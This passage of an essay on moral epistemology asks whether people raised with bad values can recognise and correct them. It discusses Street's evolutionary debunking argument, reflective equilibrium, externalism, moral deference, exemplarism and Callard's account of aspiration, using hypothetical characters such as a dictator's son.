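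White argues that learning where a belief came from seldom has any special power to discredit it. It usually matters because it reveals a more familiar problem. For example, if you learn that someone put a drug in your coffee that makes people bad at arithmetic, you should recheck your sums because you may have reasoned badly. In Cohen's case, the familiar problem is that able philosophers who know the same arguments disagree with him. He knew this before he thought about why he had gone to Oxford in 1961, and his reasons for going there add little to the problem.

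This makes Cohen's case less puzzling, but disagreement can't be the whole problem. If Marko's clan had killed everyone who doubted its code, he would meet no disagreement, and that shouldn't reassure him. The problem seems to depend on whether an upbringing would have produced the same belief even if the belief were false.

Suppose a friend of Cohen's who knows nothing about the arguments thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the distinction is sound. She then hears that he came to accept it at Oxford. If nine in ten Oxford students would accept it whether or not it was sound, his opinion gives her no evidence. If nine in ten would accept it if it were sound but only six in ten if it weren't, her odds should move from 1:1 to 9:6, which makes her 60 per cent confident that it is sound.

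Cohen knows the arguments as well as the fact that they convinced him, so he isn't in his friend's position. If the arguments are good, he may just have been lucky to hear them at Oxford. Thea can likewise say that she has seen what feuds do to families. But to check her judgement, and not only use it again, she needs to estimate how often an upbringing like hers gives people mistaken moral views. She can't do this without deciding which moral views are mistaken.

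### Street's evolutionary dilemma

Upbringing explains why Marko and Thea differ about insults, but not why both dislike pain, love their children and feel grateful for favours. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that evolution explains much of what people have in common. Creatures who thought that an action's danger to their lives was a reason to do it, or that being related to someone was a reason to hurt them, would have left few descendants.

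She thinks people inherit simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, such as feeding a hungry child. Chimpanzees seem to have similar tendencies. Moral opinions are more complex, and she thinks they vary mostly because of things like culture and upbringing. But if we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that they should kill other males' offspring, and our considered opinions about infanticide would probably be different too.

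Street asks value realists how evolution was related to the independent truths they believe in. She thinks they are in trouble whatever they answer:

- *Evolution had nothing to do with the truth.* In that case, natural selection pushed people's values about as wind and tide push a boat. A boat that nobody steers may happen to reach Bermuda, but it would be very lucky. Most of our values are probably wrong.
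- *Evolution led people towards the truth.* The obvious explanation is that ancestors who could recognise truths about value had more surviving children. Street thinks a different explanation is better. Believing that they ought to return favours helped our ancestors because it made them return favours, much as a reflex makes people pull their hands away from something hot. The belief would have been just as useful if it were false. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't need independent truths about value, and Street thinks it also explains more clearly why people have these values rather than others.

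Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, gives realists another way to answer. Evolution made people enjoy food, company and their children's welfare because these things helped them to reproduce, and people came to value what they enjoyed. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad for the person who feels it, then evolution made people value things that really are good, without giving anyone the ability to detect goodness. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, calls this kind of explanation a "pre-established harmony". Enoch's own version, as Skarsaune notes, assumes instead that survival is good.

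Skarsaune doesn't try to prove that pleasure is good. If it isn't, he says, most of our values are probably wrong, but realists would have to accept that anyway. He also thinks evolution has less influence on values that have little to do with pleasure and pain. For example, Christian ethics rejects returning harm for harm, although the impulse to retaliate may well be innate.

Street objects that such replies assume what is in question, because we would believe that pain was bad whether or not it was. *Moral Lottery* (2011) quotes a later passage in which she compares realists to a woman who insists that she has won a lottery when her only reason is that she entered it. People might have ended up with any of countless coherent sets of values. Realists think that theirs happens to be close to the right one, but can only repeat their values when asked how they know.

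The comparison with a lottery is a little unfair, since we know that each ticket has the same chance of winning, but nobody has shown that "agony is bad" and "agony is good" are equally likely to be true. Realists can also point out that we can't show that eyesight is reliable without using our eyes at some stage. But Street's explanation weakens the comparison with eyesight. Someone who is wrong about whether there is a cliff ahead is in danger because of that mistake, whereas if our ancestors were wrong that they should return favours, the mistake did them no harm.

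Even if Skarsaune's reply succeeds, it gives realists very little to say to JoJo. On this reply, a prisoner's pain is bad *for the prisoner*, which JoJo never doubted. The reply also seems to imply that the pleasure JoJo takes in torture is usually good for him. A realist who says that JoJo should care about other people's pain relies on a further claim that Skarsaune's explanation doesn't cover.

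### Checking values against each other

Realists might reply that people think about the values evolution and their parents gave them, and change them to correct for those influences. The best-known method for doing this is John Rawls's *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with the moral judgements she is most confident about and looks for principles that would explain them. When a judgement conflicts with a principle, she gives up or changes one of them, and she continues until her judgements and principles fit together. In the more demanding version, she also considers rival moral theories and the best arguments for them.

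Checking values against one another can correct a lot of mistakes. A woman who thinks that everyone deserves a fair trial, but cheers when the police beat a suspect, may notice the conflict and stop cheering. But Street points out that people can test some of their values only by relying on their other values. If nearly all of them are wrong, she says, this is like purifying contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

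In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath make a similar objection without mentioning evolution. They imagine someone who confidently judges that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. He could follow the method perfectly, bringing all his other beliefs into line with this judgement, and still be completely unreasonable.

A less extreme case shows how the method can even make someone's values worse. Vera grew up at the dictator's court and starts with three judgements, which she holds with different degrees of confidence out of ten:

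- The ruler may torture a subject who insults him (9).
- A subject may not torture another subject (8).
- Nobody may torture a child (5).

She first considers the principle that nobody may torture anyone. It fits her judgements about subjects and children, but she would have to give up her surest judgement, the one about insults. She then considers the principle that only the ruler may torture, and that he may do it to anyone. This requires her to give up only the judgement about children, so she will choose it if she wants to keep as much as possible of what she is confident about. Her values are then simpler and more consistent, but she has lost the only judgement that might have made her doubt the ruler.

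Reading more moral philosophy may not help someone who was brought up to believe that a ruler should torture people who insult him. She can study Kant and the utilitarians and conclude that their theories must be wrong because they imply that the ruler shouldn't do this. We reject theories for similar reasons when they imply that it is fine to torture innocent people.

Rawls limits the starting points to *considered* judgements, made when someone is calm, informed and not influenced by her own interests. This would exclude a judgement that Vera made in a rage, or one that she accepted only to please the ruler. But she may be calm and have nothing to gain. We could instead let her start only from judgements that are reasonable to hold. Kelly and McGrath point out that much of what matters would then be settled before the method began, and we would still need to know what makes a starting judgement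 reasonable. So reflective equilibrium is a good way to find conflicts among one's values, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will resolve them correctly.

### Knowing without being able to prove it

Some philosophers think people don't have to prove that their moral judgement is reliable before they can know anything. Externalists in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, say that whether a person's belief is justified can depend on how she is actually related to the truth, even if she can't tell by introspection. This view differs from reasons externalism, which is about reasons for action, but both imply that a person can be in the wrong without being able to notice it.

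Amia Srinivasan defends this view in *Radical Externalism* (2020) with cases that include these two:

- *Nour*, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at the home of a white friend. Her friend's father is polite and generous all evening, but she leaves convinced that he is racist. She can't point to anything he did, and wonders whether she is being oversensitive. In fact, he is racist, and she has unconsciously picked up on subtle signs that she is very good at detecting.
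- *Radha* lives in a village in India where her husband regularly beats her. She believes that she deserves it. Her family and friends all agree with her, nobody she knows has ever said otherwise, and she has thought about it carefully.

Srinivasan thinks that Nour's belief is justified and Radha's isn't, because Nour's comes from a sensitivity to racism, while Radha's comes from an ideology that would make her accept beatings whether or not she deserved them. How carefully the women think and how well their beliefs fit together can't explain the difference, since Radha does at least as well as Nour on both counts. Srinivasan isn't blaming Radha, since people can be blameless for believing something without good grounds.

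Cases about racism and violence make externalism more appealing than traditional examples do, such as the clairvoyant who doesn't know he is clairvoyant. They also depend on our already knowing that Radha doesn't deserve to be beaten. We can still use them to judge which of the two women is justified, but they can't convince someone who agrees with Radha's husband.

In *Knowing Right From Wrong* (2012), Kieran Setiya similarly denies that we have to defend our moral beliefs from neutral ground. He holds that the evidence that an act is wrong consists of the ordinary facts that make it wrong, for example that it would hurt someone badly for no good purpose. If Vera knows these facts about torture, she has the evidence against it, however well her other beliefs fit with what the ruler does. On this view, Cohen's third premise could be false about many moral disagreements, because one side may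 have better grounds even if it can't prove this to the other.

Setiya adds that a person doesn't *know* something if she is right only by accident. If people could as easily have had terrible values, it might be luck that anyone has good ones. He concludes that moral knowledge requires a connection between moral truth and human nature, so that human beings tend to find out how to live unless something prevents it. JoJo's upbringing would then be an obstacle to normal development, rather like an illness. The idea is attractive, but the long history of slavery and torture makes it hard to be confident that human nature tends toward good values.

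### What JoJo could do with this answer

JoJo feels as sure of his values as anyone. If Srinivasan is right, his confidence doesn't justify them, because his father's court would have taught him to admire cruelty whether or not it was admirable. So an externalist can say what is wrong with JoJo's position without finding a mistake in his reasoning. But if JoJo read *Radical Externalism*, he could conclude that he was like Nour, and that foreigners who objected to torture were like Radha.

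He would be wrong, but the theory wouldn't show him this. The same is true of people with good values who use externalism to reassure themselves. Thea may know that feuding is wrong without being able to prove that she is a good judge of it, but she shouldn't treat this possibility as evidence that she is one.

The cases suggest some warning signs people can look for. Confidence isn't a good guide, since Nour has doubts but is right, while Radha is sure but wrong. It is more useful to ask who benefits from a belief and what happens to people who question it. Radha's belief benefits her husband. JoJo's belief that rulers may do as they like benefits rulers, and nobody at his father's court dares to question it. JoJo could recognise this with the same common sense he would apply to a merchant who praised his own horses. That might lead him to look again at his values, though he would still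 have to assess what he found.

### What a bad upbringing may leave in place

People may also have feelings that their upbringing failed to change. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a boy from slave-owning Missouri, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has learned that helping a slave to escape is stealing, and he feels guilty about wronging Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when two men ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black, he can't bring himself to tell the truth and says the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he was too weak to do the right thing, rather than deciding that slavery is wrong.

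Jonathan Bennett uses this story in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) to show that sympathy can be better than a person's principles. He contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who admired SS men for carrying out mass murder despite the strain on their feelings. Bennett thinks people should use their sympathies to check their principles, which Huck never does. But he doesn't think they should always follow their sympathies, which can be short-sighted, as when a parent can't bear to give a child painful treatment.

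Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). On her reading, Huck has talked with Jim about his hopes and fears during their journey and has come to see him as a person like himself, though he never puts this into words. This recognition, and not just a soft heart, stops him from handing Jim over. In the terms used for JoJo's case, Huck's motivating reason is also a very good normative reason, although he believes he has no good reason.

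If Arpaly is right, people can respond to reasons that they would deny having, and they may lose those responses when they try to make their values consistent. If Huck applied reflective equilibrium to his views about slavery, he could easily discard his reluctance to betray Jim, just as Vera discarded her judgement about children. He would do better to ask why the reluctance keeps coming back.

But a feeling isn't right just because it conflicts with someone's principles. A gentle person may have cruel impulses, and Marko could still feel ashamed of apologising long after deciding that feuds were wrong. It helps to ask whether a feeling gets stronger as one learns more about the people it concerns. Huck's sympathy grew as he got to know Jim, whereas contempt often depends on keeping one's distance. JoJo knows exactly how much pain his prisoners are in, but he has never got to know any of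 them the way Huck got to know Jim.

Michele Moody-Adams thinks people can find grounds for doubt in their culture as well as in their feelings. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), she argues that no culture is so uniform that its members can't question what it teaches. Anyone who can say that a practice is right can also imagine that it isn't. She doubts the excuse that ancient slave-owners could not have known better. She thinks many people who claim such ignorance have chosen not to find out what they could and should have known, which she calls *affected ignorance*. Aristotle, who defended slavery, mentions contemporaries who thought it was unjust and rested only on force.

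Her argument works well for Marko. His family admires people who protect others, and widows across the valley could tell him what they lost in its feuds. If he avoids them because he doesn't want to hear it, his ignorance is partly his own doing. JoJo is harder to judge. His prisoners tell him every day that what he is doing is terrible, but his father began teaching him to ignore such objections when he was a small child, and even the JoJo who spent a year abroad came home unchanged. A culture can contain grounds for doubt that some of its members may be unable to recognise.

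## Learning values from people who have them right

Someone whose own feelings and culture give him no doubts might still learn from another person. Suppose JoJo's tutor dares to tell him that torture is wrong, while his father tells him that it is a ruler's privilege. JoJo has to decide which of them understands how to live, using judgement that his father shaped.

### Why a good teacher is hard to recognise

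In Plato's *Meno*, a young aristocrat named Meno asks Socrates whether people acquire virtue by being taught, by practice, by nature or in some other way. Socrates answers that he doesn't even know what virtue is. Meno then asks how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is, and how they would recognise it if they found it.

Socrates and Meno face the same difficulty when they look for people who teach virtue. A politician called Anytus insists that the sophists, who taught for money, ruin their pupils, but he admits that he has never dealt with one, so Socrates asks how he can know whether they are good or bad. Anytus recommends learning from any respectable Athenian instead. Socrates replies that the statesman Themistocles had his son taught to ride standing upright on a horse, yet the son never became as good a man as his father. So even if we could identify good people,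 they might not be able to pass on what makes them good.

Michael Cholbi gave the first difficulty a modern form in 2007, calling it the *credentials problem*. Only non-experts need someone else's moral expertise, but they don't know enough to tell whether advice about a complicated situation is correct. So the people who need a moral expert can't identify one, even if there are plenty.

The first part is exaggerated, since a doctor who is wise about dying patients might need advice about a war. But the second part shows how ethics differs from medicine. A patient who can't assess a diagnosis can still see whether his rash clears up. If JoJo follows the tutor's advice, he will see his prisoners go home, but he needs a moral view to judge this a success.

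Cholbi (2018) argued in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that experts need to know moral theory to advise other people. A theory would at least give JoJo something to examine besides the tutor's confidence. But he might reject any theory that forbids torture, as Vera would at the same court.

### Testing the father against the tutor

JoJo could begin by comparing his father's track record with the tutor's. Suppose he lists twenty moral questions on which he has a firm opinion. Both men agree with him on twelve, such as whether a guest may steal from his host. They disagree on the other eight, which all concern how a ruler should treat his subjects, and JoJo sides with his father every time. By his count, his father gets twenty right and the tutor gets twelve. If he leaves out the disputed questions, they both get twelve out of twelve. The test could expose someone who approves of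 robbing hosts, but here it either favours the father or gives a tie.

JoJo might learn more from the times he has changed his mind. When he was twelve, his father told him to drop a friend whose family had fallen out of favour. The tutor warned JoJo that he would come to think this was shabby, and he did. The tutor was right by JoJo's own standards, and a few more cases like this would give JoJo some reason to listen when the tutor says he is wrong about something else. But if JoJo has never changed his mind about torture or anything like it, he can trust the tutor on that subject only by assuming that someone who is right about friendship is also right about how to treat prisoners.

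Consistency is a worse guide. JoJo's father thinks rulers may do as they like, and he has acted on this for thirty years. The tutor says nobody deserves cruelty, but he used to beat JoJo for bad spelling and kept quiet about the prisoners until now. Cholbi thought a moral expert shouldn't be indifferent to her own advice, so JoJo might also check whether each man lives by what he teaches. His father follows his own teaching more faithfully than the tutor does. People who care about many things have more chances to contradict themselves than people with one brutal rule.

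The tutor does better than the father on a test of impartiality, at least if impartiality means having nothing to gain. The father benefits from his view of rulers, whereas the tutor is risking his life. JoJo can apply this test without new values. It shows that the tutor is probably sincere, though fanatics also risk their lives. If impartiality instead means giving everyone's interests equal weight, JoJo will deny that a ruler should be impartial, so he would have to accept what the tutor is trying to teach him before he could use the test.

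So JoJo has reason to hear the tutor out, but not yet to trust him about torture. What he could gain by listening depends on how the tutor tries to teach him.

### Taking someone's word for it

The quickest way would be moral deference, which means accepting a moral judgement because someone else makes it, without understanding the reasons for it. JoJo could release the prisoners simply because the tutor says he should.

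People constantly defer to others on non-moral questions. If a stranger says the stadium is on 21st Street, you go to 21st Street. But it would seem odd to decide that a war was unjust only because the stranger said so. Sarah McGrath examines this contrast in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). The contrast is especially puzzling for moral realists, because if there are independent moral facts, we would expect some people to know them better than others and the rest of us to benefit from asking them.

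In *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Davia and Palmira suggest an explanation for our unease about moral deference. They compare it with deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than you are, which seems suspicious on any subject. This might explain why nobody minds when four-year-old Thea believes her father about sharing figs. It also suggests that our unease shouldn't stop JoJo from deferring, since he is much worse placed than most people to judge cruelty.

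Alison Hills thinks people who defer to others on moral questions miss something even if their adviser is reliable. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to realise it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now *know* that it is wrong. But Eleanor doesn't understand why, because she can't explain it or work out what it implies about wearing leather shoes. Hills wants a person to be "her own moral compass" and not just have access to one. Altepeter, in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, connects this with Aristotle's idea that virtuous people are themselves a measure of what is right.

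Paulina Sliwa objects in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that Hills's notion of understanding is too narrow, because it can't account for what people learn from their own experience. Someone who has been bereaved may know what not to say at a funeral without being able to explain why. For Sliwa, moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. Even on this view, Eleanor seems to lack something, because she has acquired one piece of knowledge but not the ability to find out more.

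The *Meno* contains a version of this dispute. Socrates points out that a man with a correct opinion about the road to Larisa will get there just as well as a man who knows the way. He thinks knowledge is better because people tend to lose correct opinions unless they work out the reason for them. If JoJo believes the tutor without understanding why torture is wrong, he may later go back to believing his father.

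Even so, the prisoners would prefer a ruler who released them without understanding why to one who was still thinking about it. Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, gives an argument that explains why they are right:

1. Other things being equal, people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong.
2. Sometimes another person is more likely than you to judge correctly what is wrong.
3. If deferring to that person would reduce your risk of doing wrong, and other things are equal, you ought to defer.

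Suppose a voter has supported five wars and later decided that four of them were unjust, while her friend saw this from the start each time. If nothing else distinguishes the sixth war, following her own first impression is much riskier than following her friend's. Her later judgements also give her a way to pick an adviser. In a version called *Moral Deference*, Enoch agrees that there is "something fishy" about deferring, but he thinks it can be admirable and even obligatory.

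Robert Howell's *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* shows that Hills and Enoch can both be largely right. Howell explains that it might almost always be right to defer when finding out for yourself would be burdensome, even though it would be better to have gained the knowledge without deferring. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) also grants Hills that testimony doesn't produce understanding, but denies that people would understand more if they ignored reliable advice. Eleanor could believe her friend and still think about the reasons later.

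Gopal Sreenivasan's *A plea for moral deference* rejects the consensus that something is wrong with deferring to others on moral questions. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, agrees that something is wrong, but thinks the usual explanations, which appeal to understanding, feeling, virtue or autonomy, all fail.

The main trouble with deference for JoJo is that he has practised it all his life. He got his view of torture by believing his father, and he would get the opposite view by believing the tutor. The prisoners would go free only in the second case, so Enoch's argument helps them only if JoJo has already chosen the right man to believe.

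### When people admire the wrong person

JoJo might choose by asking whom he admires. Linda Zagzebski bases a moral theory on this idea in *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017). She compares moral words with words like "water". People could talk about water long before chemists discovered that it was H₂O, because they could point to some and mean "stuff like that". Zagzebski thinks we can pick out good people, whom she calls *exemplars*, in the same way, without first knowing what makes them good. She defines a virtue as a trait we admire in exemplars, and a good life as one they would want. We learn what makes exemplars good by studying them, as chemists studied water.

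We pick out exemplars by admiring them. Zagzebski requires this admiration to survive reflection, and she thinks it makes people want to imitate the person they admire. That would help with one problem with deference, because someone who admires a person for hiding refugees has started to care about the same things, instead of just accepting that person's judgment.

Admiration can rest on false beliefs. Jean Vanier, one of Zagzebski's exemplars, founded L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. In 2020, after his death, an inquiry for L'Arche reported that he had drawn at least six women into manipulative sexual relationships. People who had admired him for his gentleness could see from these facts that they had been wrong about him, without having to stop admiring gentleness.

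JoJo knows what his father, the dictator, does and admires him for it. His upbringing has trained the admiration that is supposed to pick out moral exemplars, so reflection won't necessarily correct it, and the courtiers will confirm it. If the courtiers use "good person" to mean "someone like *him*" and point at the dictator, they will discover by studying him that good people are merciless. Someone who points at gin and calls it water can be corrected by people who know water, but a courtier would need to meet people who admire someone else, and then decide whose admiration to trust.

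Still, people often admire more than their teachers intended. JoJo's father has taught him to admire nerve. Suppose a prisoner called Sami refuses to name his friends, knowing exactly what he will suffer for it. JoJo may admire Sami, though nobody at court would approve. But he would still have to notice that Sami is brave for other people's sake. Otherwise, he might admire only Sami's toughness and treat it as a challenge to his own skill.

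### Learning to look again

The tutor could try to help him notice. Iris Murdoch's example in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) illustrates the change this could involve. A mother-in-law thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife good-hearted but common, noisy and tiresomely juvenile, though she always behaves perfectly towards her. Murdoch supposes that the couple have moved abroad or that the wife has died, so any change must happen in the mother-in-law's mind. The mother-in-law reflects that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and tells herself, "Let me look again." Gradually she comes to see her daughter-in-law as refreshingly simple and delightfully youthful.

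Murdoch wanted to show that people can do important moral work without deciding or doing anything that others could observe. She called this work *attention*, a word she took from Simone Weil, and used it to mean a just and loving way of looking at a particular person. The mother-in-law in her example changes gradually and on purpose, rather than by conversion. She doesn't reason from a new principle, and she may not learn any new facts.

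The mother-in-law in Murdoch's story could be deceiving herself, as Murdoch recognises. A mother who wanted peace in the family might talk herself into finding a cruel daughter-in-law "spirited". We accept the change of view in Murdoch's story partly because the mother-in-law suspects herself of jealousy, a familiar cause of unfairness, and tries to correct for it.

The mother-in-law does this alone, but a teacher can direct someone else's attention. The tutor could ask JoJo what Sami's friends are like, or why he thinks Sami hums at night. To answer, JoJo would have to think about Sami as a particular person, which he has never done with a prisoner. But the mother-in-law already wants to be fair, so she has a motive to look again. JoJo may look at Sami only for as long as it amuses him. JoJo's father also directs his attention, by teaching him to watch for disrespect in lowered eyes.

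### Acting on a reason one grasps only in part

Agnes Callard explains how people can try to acquire a value they don't yet have, which she calls *aspiration*. One of her examples is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019) names the student Jane in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Jane wants to love classical music but can't say what she expects to get out of it. She has to force herself to listen to symphonies, and promises herself chocolate if she keeps going. Brad, in the same class, wants only a good grade and wouldn't mind if he never saw the point of music. Jane wants a good grade too, but would reject any method of getting one that didn't help her appreciate music.

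It is hard to say why Jane is listening. If she says that music is valuable in itself, she overstates her love for it, but if she mentions only the grade, she sounds like Brad. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) argues that Jane acts on a proleptic reason, the special kind people have when they pursue something whose value they know they can't yet fully appreciate. One side of this reason appeals to Jane as she is now, with her interest in grades and chocolate, and the other reflects the music-lover she is trying to become. Jane is trying to grasp the reason herself, whereas in Williams's proleptic blame a critic treats someone as already having a reason.

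A person learning new values needs teachers, because she can't yet judge well whether she is improving. But Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, says that aspirants look for mentors because they can't do the work alone, not because they want someone to do it for them. She remembers a teacher who listened intently to whatever her students said and often replied, "Another sentence." Callard would panic, and then find that she had one. The teacher didn't supply the thought or tell her what to value, so this was very different from deference. Callard thinks parents may have to understand the value of an education on behalf of small children, but that treating college students this way would be disrespectful.

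### Between internalism and externalism

Callard argues that these reasons aren't internal. Some changes in values follow from what a person already cares about. When Callard visited relatives in Hungary as a vegetarian, she decided that refusing their food made her a bad guest. Because she already valued hospitality, she set out to eat meat and even to enjoy it. But when she began graduate work in classics, she could have said only that she wanted a fulfilling life. She was trying to find out what was valuable about classics, so she didn't choose it as a means to something she already valued.

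The usual kind of externalism doesn't fit Jane's case well either, because her reason connects with her present concerns and she brings about the change herself instead of undergoing a conversion. Callard rejects the assumption that if a change doesn't follow from a person's existing values, it must be something that happens to her.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes the difficulty as a dilemma adapted from Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from a person's old values, she hasn't created anything new in herself. If it doesn't follow from them, she doesn't seem to have brought it about herself. Callard answers that the later self sets the standard for the earlier one. Jane goes to class because of her present desires, but whether she is making progress depends on the standards of the music-lover she is trying to become, whom she doesn't yet fully understand.

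Katsafanas doubts that we need a new kind of reason. He used to hate running but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and meeting a challenge. These desires were enough to get him started, and as running became easier he discovered other things to enjoy, until he loved it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons at every stage, though they changed. Jane might similarly want to know what people she respects hear in music. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, adds that partly grasping something's value can be enough to attract a person to it. He complains that Callard's student seems to respect music without wanting to listen to it.

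This is a good reply on behalf of Williams, because a sound deliberative route could lead from Jane's curiosity to the class. It works less well if a reason is only as strong as the desire behind it. Callard struggled through thousands of pages of translation, and her early glimpse of what classics had to offer may have been too faint to justify so much work. Katsafanas can answer that she found new reasons as she went. But then someone whose start is long and unrewarding has little reason to continue, even if she would eventually discover something wonderful.

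Callard's account also doesn't refute externalism as a general claim. If Jane has a reason that no deliberation from her present motives could reach, Williams is wrong about her, and an externalist may call the reason external. Callard adds that a person can begin to respond to such a reason before she sees it clearly.

### Whether people can aspire to bad values

Suppose the gentle man who joined the dictator's court did so in the same spirit as Jane. He senses something magnificent in how the dictator treats people, and though he can't say what it is, he expects to understand it later. He makes himself watch the torture, rewards himself afterwards with wine, and asks the courtiers whether he is starting to see it properly. If a half-understood reason makes Jane's efforts rational, it seems to make his rational too.

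Callard's book discusses someone who wants to be a gangster, and she says he isn't aspiring. In an interview for 18Forty's *How to Change Ourselves and Our Lives*, she explains that trying to value something counts as aspiration only if it really is valuable. According to Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, Callard thinks that what the would-be gangster wants, once spelled out, is power or wealth. He is ambitious, but he has no further value to discover.

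This makes sense if value realism is true, but it gives the newcomer no way to tell that he is on the wrong path. Jane also can't describe what she is looking for, and either of them might find nothing. Thomason points out that people trying to like something often can't tell whether they are succeeding or only pretending. Her example is someone in a yoga class who wonders whether she feels relaxed or is just telling herself she does. The newcomer may wonder the same about his admiration, and the courtiers will assure him that it is real.

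Thomason also worries that Callard builds too much morality into what people can aspire to. Motörhead's singer Lemmy Kilmister said his band would be the dirtiest in rock and roll, and if they moved in next door, your lawn would die. The band could turn up their amplifiers, practise playing faster and slowly discover what was good about that sound. It would be odd to deny that they were aspiring just because the good was hard to describe to people who hated the noise.

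If we accept goods like this one, Callard's restriction excludes less than it seems to. Young Marko admires his great-uncle's sense of honour before he can understand it. Honour is worth something, so Marko is trying to appreciate a real value, and he may succeed. But he also learns from his great-uncle to rank honour above other people's lives. Callard can deny that the newcomer aspires to cruelty, but she can't say that Marko has nothing to discover. He could become very good at seeing what honour requires while his ranking got worse.

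The requirement also limits what the tutor can do for JoJo. Mercy may be well worth learning to value, but JoJo can't start to aspire to it until something about it attracts him, however faintly. His admiration for Sami might be enough, if it makes him curious about what Sami is protecting. If he visits the cell only because he wants the tutor to think well of him, he is in Brad's position, and he will stop going once he has the tutor's approval.
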